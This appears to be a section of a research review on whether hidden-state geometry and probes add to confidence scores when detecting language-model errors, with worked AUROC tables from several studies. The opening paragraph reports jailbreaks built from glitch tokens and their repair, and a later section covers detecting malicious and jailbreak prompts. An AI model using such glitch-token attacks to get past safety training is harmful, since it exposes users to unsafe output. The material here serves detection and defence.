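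The rarity of glitch tokens offers less protection against jailbreaks, because an attacker can deliberately include them. In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, attacks built on glitch tokens produced unsafe output 96% of the time on average, and GlitchEdit reduced that to 3%. When Tang and colleagues tested GlitchPatch by inserting glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model, the rate of unsafe output was 23%, and it fell to 6% after the repair. The gap between 96% and 23% is so large that the choice of tokens, requests or models must matter a great deal. A developer can list a model's glitch tokens in advance and replace them in incoming prompts, which GlitchPatch does while adding less than 0.1% delay on average.

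## Does geometry add anything to the model's own confidence?

Most of the studies so far compare a geometric score with a confidence score to see which has the higher AUROC. But a developer can use both, and the model computes its probabilities anyway, so it would be more useful to test whether adding a geometric score to them catches more failures.

### Beating a baseline and adding to it

Suppose a model gives two false answers, A and B, and two true ones, C and D. Each answer has three risk scores, one based on the model's confidence and two, X and Y, based on geometry.

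| Answer | Confidence | X | Y | Confidence + X | Confidence + Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (false) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| B (false) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| C (true) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| D (true) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| **AUROC** | **0.75** | **0.75** | **0.75** | **0.75** | **1.00** |

Confidence, X and Y each rank three of the four false-true pairs correctly. Confidence and X both wrongly rank C above B, so adding X to confidence changes nothing. Y wrongly ranks D above A instead, and the sum of confidence and Y ranks all four pairs correctly.

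A score can therefore be useful even if it does worse in the direct comparison. In the fact-checking test described earlier, Vazhentsev and colleagues found that density detected false claims less well than a probability-based score, but the two together did better than either alone. A score that beats perplexity must add something to it, because one could use the score instead, but it may add nothing to a detector that also uses the answer's length and the agreement among several samples.

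To measure added value, researchers can do the following:

1. For each answer, collect the signals that are available without geometry, such as token probabilities, agreement across samples, length and features of the question.
2. Train a classifier to predict failure from these signals.
3. Train a second classifier on the same signals plus the geometric score.
4. Compare the two AUROCs on subjects that neither classifier has seen. The increase is the added value.

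The baseline needs to be broad. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) points out that reasoning length, answer form and problem difficulty all predict correctness, so a probe can score well using these alone. The test set should cover subjects that are absent from the training set, because models make more errors on some subjects than on others, and a geometric score might help only by revealing the subject. At the very least, all answers to one question should be kept together in either the training set or the test set. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports that an earlier paper's results on the same model were too high, partly because examples built from the same source item appeared in both sets.

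### Why intrinsic dimension tracks surprisal

There is good reason to expect some overlap between geometry and confidence. Viswanathan and colleagues took the 2,244 texts from their shuffling experiment, in their original word order, and compared the intrinsic dimension (ID) of each text's tokens with its average surprisal. In all four models, less predictable texts tended to have a higher ID. The correlation appeared in the early layers, long before the model computes its final probabilities. In OPT-6.7B, the rank correlation was 0.69 or 0.73, depending on how many neighbours they used to estimate ID.

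They explain the link in three steps:

1. **From hidden states to scores.** The matrix that turns the last hidden state into one score per vocabulary item can stretch or flatten a set of points but can't add dimensions. In Llama 3 8B, the log ID of the last hidden states and the log ID of the scores had a correlation of 0.98.
2. **From scores to entropy.** The entropy of the next-token probabilities measures how widely the model spreads its prediction. The log ID of the scores had a correlation of 0.6 with this entropy, averaged over the text.
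3. **From entropy to surprisal.** Entropy is the surprisal that the model expects. Over a thousand tokens, the expected and actual averages came out about equal.

The early layers fit in because their ID has a correlation of more than 0.6 with the ID of the last layer.

Only the second step is surprising, since a set of points can have many dimensions for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. Viswanathan and colleagues support it with a simplified case. Suppose that $D$ tokens share all the probability, and that every way of dividing it among them is equally likely. The expected entropy is then

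$$\mathbb{E}[H]=\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\cdots+\frac1D\right)-1$$

in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. The sum in brackets is called the harmonic number of $D$. With two tokens the expected entropy is 0.5, with 10 it is about 1.93 and with 40 about 3.28. For large $D$ it is close to $\ln D-0.42$, so each doubling of $D$ adds about 0.69. (Viswanathan and colleagues treat $D$ as the dimension. Strictly, the possible divisions form a set with $D-1$ dimensions, because the last token gets whatever probability is left, but this makes little difference at these sizes.)

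The simplified case assumes a link between dimension and uncertainty that may not hold in real text. If the model were certain of every next token in a text, but the tokens were all different, the scores would spread over many directions and the entropy would still be close to zero. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general proof.

A correlation of 0.6 also means that entropy and log ID share only about 36% of their variation. The rest of the variation in log ID could be useful extra information or noise, and the correlation can't show which.

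The link between intrinsic dimension (ID) and surprisal is also less reliable when ID is measured by comparing the last tokens of different texts, as Yin and colleagues did to detect false answers. Viswanathan and colleagues list three earlier such correlations for last-token datasets: 0.51, 0.13 and −0.46. Only the first was statistically significant. Local intrinsic dimension (LID) at the last token may therefore overlap less with the model's confidence, though that doesn't make it a better detector.

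### Dimension against entropy on malicious prompts

Viswanathan and colleagues also tested whether ID can distinguish malicious prompts from benign ones. They ran each prompt through Llama 3 8B, measured the ID of its tokens at every layer and trained a logistic regression on these numbers.

They compared it with a logistic regression on entropy, also measured at every layer. A language model normally makes a prediction only after its last layer, so they used the tuned lens, which learns to convert each earlier layer's hidden states into next-token probabilities. The entropy of those probabilities measures how uncertain the model would be if it stopped at that layer.

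They used three public datasets, which they call MALICIOUS, JAILBREAK and ATTACK. The main test included only prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens, and they repeated it for shorter ranges. The accuracies were:

| Length in tokens | MALICIOUS, ID | MALICIOUS, entropy | JAILBREAK, ID | JAILBREAK, entropy | ATTACK, ID | ATTACK, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100–200 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
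| 200–300 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 300–400 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 400–500 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 500–600 | 0.97 | 0.92 | – | – | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 500–1,000 (main test) | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

For prompts under 500 tokens, entropy did better than ID in all 12 comparisons, partly because estimates of ID are poor for short prompts. At 500 to 600 tokens, ID did better in both comparisons, but entropy did better on the same two datasets over the full range of prompt lengths in the main test.

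The JAILBREAK results are harder to explain. ID was far better than entropy on long prompts and far worse on short ones. Entropy's accuracy was 0.98 on prompts of 400 to 500 tokens but 0.65 in the main test. A small change in length shouldn't make a model's uncertainty so much less informative. Perhaps the long prompts in this dataset come from different sources than the short ones, or there are too few of them for a stable result.

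The ATTACK dataset contained only attacks, so Viswanathan and colleagues took its benign texts from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books, papers and code. A classifier could do well on this dataset just by telling prompts from articles. Both logistic regressions also beat two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, which had accuracies between 0.52 and 0.80. But the guard models had to apply general safety rules, while the logistic regressions learned from examples in the same datasets.

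Viswanathan and colleagues call ID and entropy "complementary", and there is some support for this. Around layer 20 of Llama, ID had a correlation of about −0.5 with entropy there, which leaves most of the variation in each unexplained by the other. But although they had already computed everything needed to train a classifier on both measures, they didn't train one, so their results don't show whether ID adds anything to entropy.

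### Deciding when to withhold a text

An older study, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022), did combine geometry with confidence. The researchers wanted a system to withhold summaries and translations that were likely to be bad. They fine-tuned their summariser, PEGASUS, which is small by today's standards, on BBC news articles.

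When given CNN articles, a summarization model sometimes wrote "All images are copyrighted" as the summary. Perplexity was worse than guessing at detecting unfamiliar articles from CNN and the Daily Mail (AUROC 0.424), because the model was on average more confident about them than about BBC articles.

Their density score was a relative Mahalanobis distance. They averaged the hidden states of each summary, measured the distance from that average to BBC summaries, and subtracted its distance to the summaries the model wrote for general web text. The score detected the CNN and Daily Mail articles with an AUROC of 0.958.

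But an unfamiliar article can still get a good summary, so Ren and colleagues asked people to rate 100 summaries from each of four collections, with three ratings per summary, and tested how well each score predicted the ratings. They combined perplexity and density in two ways. The first method ranked all summaries by each score and added the two ranks. The second was a linear regression on perplexity and the density scores of the article and the summary, trained to predict an automatic quality measure.

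The table shows Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that a score ranks in the same order as the ratings minus the share it ranks in the opposite order. A value of 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Density | Both, ranks added | Both, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news (familiar) | 0.256 | 0.053 | 0.250 | 0.235 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.186 | 0.177 | 0.350 | 0.402 |
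| Reddit stories | 0.081 | 0.214 | 0.168 | 0.170 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.068 | 0.314 | 0.237 | 0.250 |
| All four merged | 0.300 | 0.385 | 0.415 | 0.422 |

Adding density to perplexity didn't help on familiar articles, but it helped a good deal when Ren and colleagues merged the collections. Some of that gain came from telling the collections apart, since people rated the BBC summaries much higher than the dialogue summaries (0.70 against 0.38 on average, out of 1). But averaged over the four separate collections, tau still rose from 0.15 for perplexity alone to 0.25 for the summed ranks of perplexity and density. Each of these correlations has a standard error of about 0.07, so the differences between collections are uncertain.

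The merged result was only slightly better than the 0.381 scored by a separate model that checked whether the article implied the summary. On the BBC articles, that model scored 0.337, better than either combination in the table, though it takes more compute to run.

Translation gave a similar result. On familiar text, combining the scores raised tau only from 0.309 to between 0.318 and 0.323. With nine other collections merged in, combining the scores raised tau from 0.286 to between 0.352 and 0.361.

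Density therefore helped mainly when inputs differed from the training data. Ren and colleagues could easily identify such inputs because they had fine-tuned their model on one kind of article. A general-purpose chatbot learns from a huge range of text, so it is much less clear which questions should count as unfamiliar.

### Adding density on datasets the detector hasn't seen

Vazhentsev and colleagues ran a similar test on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. To see whether their detectors worked on unfamiliar tasks, they left out one dataset, trained the detectors on 400 examples from each of the others, and tested them on the one left out. This resembles the test on new subjects described above.

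The next table compares the probability of the whole answer with two detectors that combine that probability with density: a regression and the hybrid method HUQ. The figures are prediction rejection ratios, where 0 is no better than a random order and 1 is ideal. Two datasets appear twice because the researchers judged quality by word overlap with a reference text and by AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency.

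| Left-out dataset | Probability | Regression | HUQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum (dialogue summaries), overlap | 0.452 | 0.207 | 0.413 |
| SamSum, consistency | 0.218 | 0.314 | 0.229 |
| MedQUAD (medical questions), overlap | 0.297 | 0.304 | 0.293 |
| MedQUAD, consistency | 0.356 | 0.304 | 0.355 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.582 | 0.598 | 0.644 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.277 | 0.122 | 0.283 |
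| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 0.405 | 0.681 | 0.770 |
| **Average** | **0.370** | **0.361** | **0.427** |

On average, the regression did slightly worse than probability alone and HUQ did better, but nearly all of HUQ's gain came from MMLU. Over the other six rows, HUQ averaged 0.370 and probability averaged 0.364.

The gains were often larger when the training and test examples came from the same dataset. On XSum, the BBC summaries that Ren and colleagues also used, probability had a ratio of −0.343 when the researchers judged quality by word overlap, which means the model was more confident about its worse summaries. Adding density raised the ratio to 0.372. However, the regression could learn from labelled examples that high probability indicated a worse summary on this dataset, whereas the baseline always treated it as indicating a better one. A regression trained on probability alone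 would have been a fairer comparison.

### Combining hidden-state features with probabilities

Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, combined confidence with measures of how much an answer's hidden states change as they pass through the model. They compared the states at every second layer with those two layers later, using cosine similarity and a distance measure, and averaged the results over the answer's tokens. These features are geometric only in a broad sense, because they don't involve any neighbours.

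They trained a small neural network on these features, on statistics of the token probabilities, and on both together. They tested six models in English and Arabic, and GPT-4o labelled the answers. HalluScore, one of their datasets, is a set of Arabic questions designed to test for hallucinations. Averaged over the six models, the AUROCs were:

| Training data | Test data | Probabilities | Probabilities and hidden-state features |
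|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, English | TruthfulQA, English | 0.645 | 0.708 |
| TruthfulQA, Arabic | TruthfulQA, Arabic | 0.642 | 0.733 |
| HalluScore, Arabic | HalluScore, Arabic | 0.574 | 0.683 |
| TruthfulQA, English | TruthfulQA, Arabic | 0.573 | 0.591 |
| TruthfulQA, Arabic | TruthfulQA, English | 0.583 | 0.572 |

Within a dataset, adding hidden-state features to probabilities raised the AUROC by 0.06 to 0.11. Across languages, the average gain almost disappeared. Much of that drop came from one model, Silma, whose AUROC fell from about 0.65 to about 0.39 when the detector used both probability and hidden-state features. The gain shrank less between datasets in the same language. The full detector, which also used attention features, beat probabilities alone by 0.095 within a dataset and by 0.082 between the two Arabic datasets.

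The baseline was weak, though, because it left out answer length and agreement across samples. *The Illusion of Progress* found that false answers tend to be longer in HaluEval too. The HalluScore results are also very uncertain because, judging by the F1 scores, Phi-4-mini answered only about nine of the 206 test questions correctly, which is too few for a reliable AUROC.

### Adding hidden states to a broad baseline

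Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, used a much stronger baseline. They trained a separate predictor on each of five kinds of information:

- the answer itself, such as the chosen letter;
- its form, including its length;
- its text;
- token probabilities, agreement across samples and stated confidence;
- the prompt.

Another classifier then combined the five predictions. To measure what the hidden states added, they gave this classifier a sixth prediction, from a probe on a layer about 70% of the way through the model. They also checked that the five-prediction baseline was not much worse than any of its parts, since a badly built baseline would exaggerate the gain from the probe.

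One study tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In the first, the model read a description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to recall its official identifier. Adding hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.0016 for Qwen and 0.0040 for Llama. In the second, which was multiple choice, the gains were 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. All four gains were statistically significant.

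The recall task left almost no room for improvement. Li and colleagues counted an answer as an error only if its identifier did not exist, so a real identifier for the wrong technique counted as correct. A detector can find these errors by learning which identifiers are real, and the same identifiers could appear in both the training and test data. For Qwen, the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983.

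The multiple-choice result is more informative. Probes on the hidden states were weaker detectors there than on the recall task, yet they added more to the baseline, just as Y does in the example at the start of this section. Llama's gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039 when the baseline included the model's full response as well as the option it chose. When Vazhentsev and colleagues tested their detectors on left-out datasets, the largest gain was also on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives a baseline little text or length to use. But all the questions were about cybersecurity, so the test doesn't show whether the gain would carry over to a new subject.

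These gains come from a probe that reads the whole hidden state. A single number computed from that state, such as its LID, would probably add less. It could still detect something the probe missed, because the probe was linear and had no stored neighbours to compare against. No published test appears to add LID or hubness to a baseline this broad.

### When several answers are available

Kirin's study suggests that how much hidden states add also depends on what else a developer has the resources to compute. It used Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same layers four times for each token. On the GSM8K maths problems, length and token confidence together had an AUROC of 0.731, and adding a probe on the hidden states raised it to 0.797.

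But Kirin found two flaws in that test. The text given to the probe ended where the correct number first appeared, so its length depended on whether the model got the answer right. Many of the answers marked wrong were also unfinished. With a limit of 224 tokens, 61% of answers counted as correct, compared with 94% of readable answers when the limit was 448.

Kirin therefore ran a cleaner test on logic puzzles, using only the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning and excluding cases where the model had already stated an answer. The probe's AUROC for predicting whether the final answer would be correct was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence.

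Most of that lead may reflect the difficulty of the puzzles. On a second set of 1,164 questions, token confidence combined with simple facts about the question did about as well as the hidden states. Adding the hidden states raised the AUROC by about 0.05, but the margin of error included zero.

Question difficulty can't fully explain the probe's success, because when it scored two attempts at the same question, it gave the correct one the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs. However, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, so much of this information was already in the visible text.

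Finally, Kirin tested whether the probe could help decide which questions to leave unanswered after the model had attempted each one several times. The probe added no measurable benefit over a baseline that included how much the attempts agreed. Hidden states may still be worth reading when a developer can generate only one answer per question.
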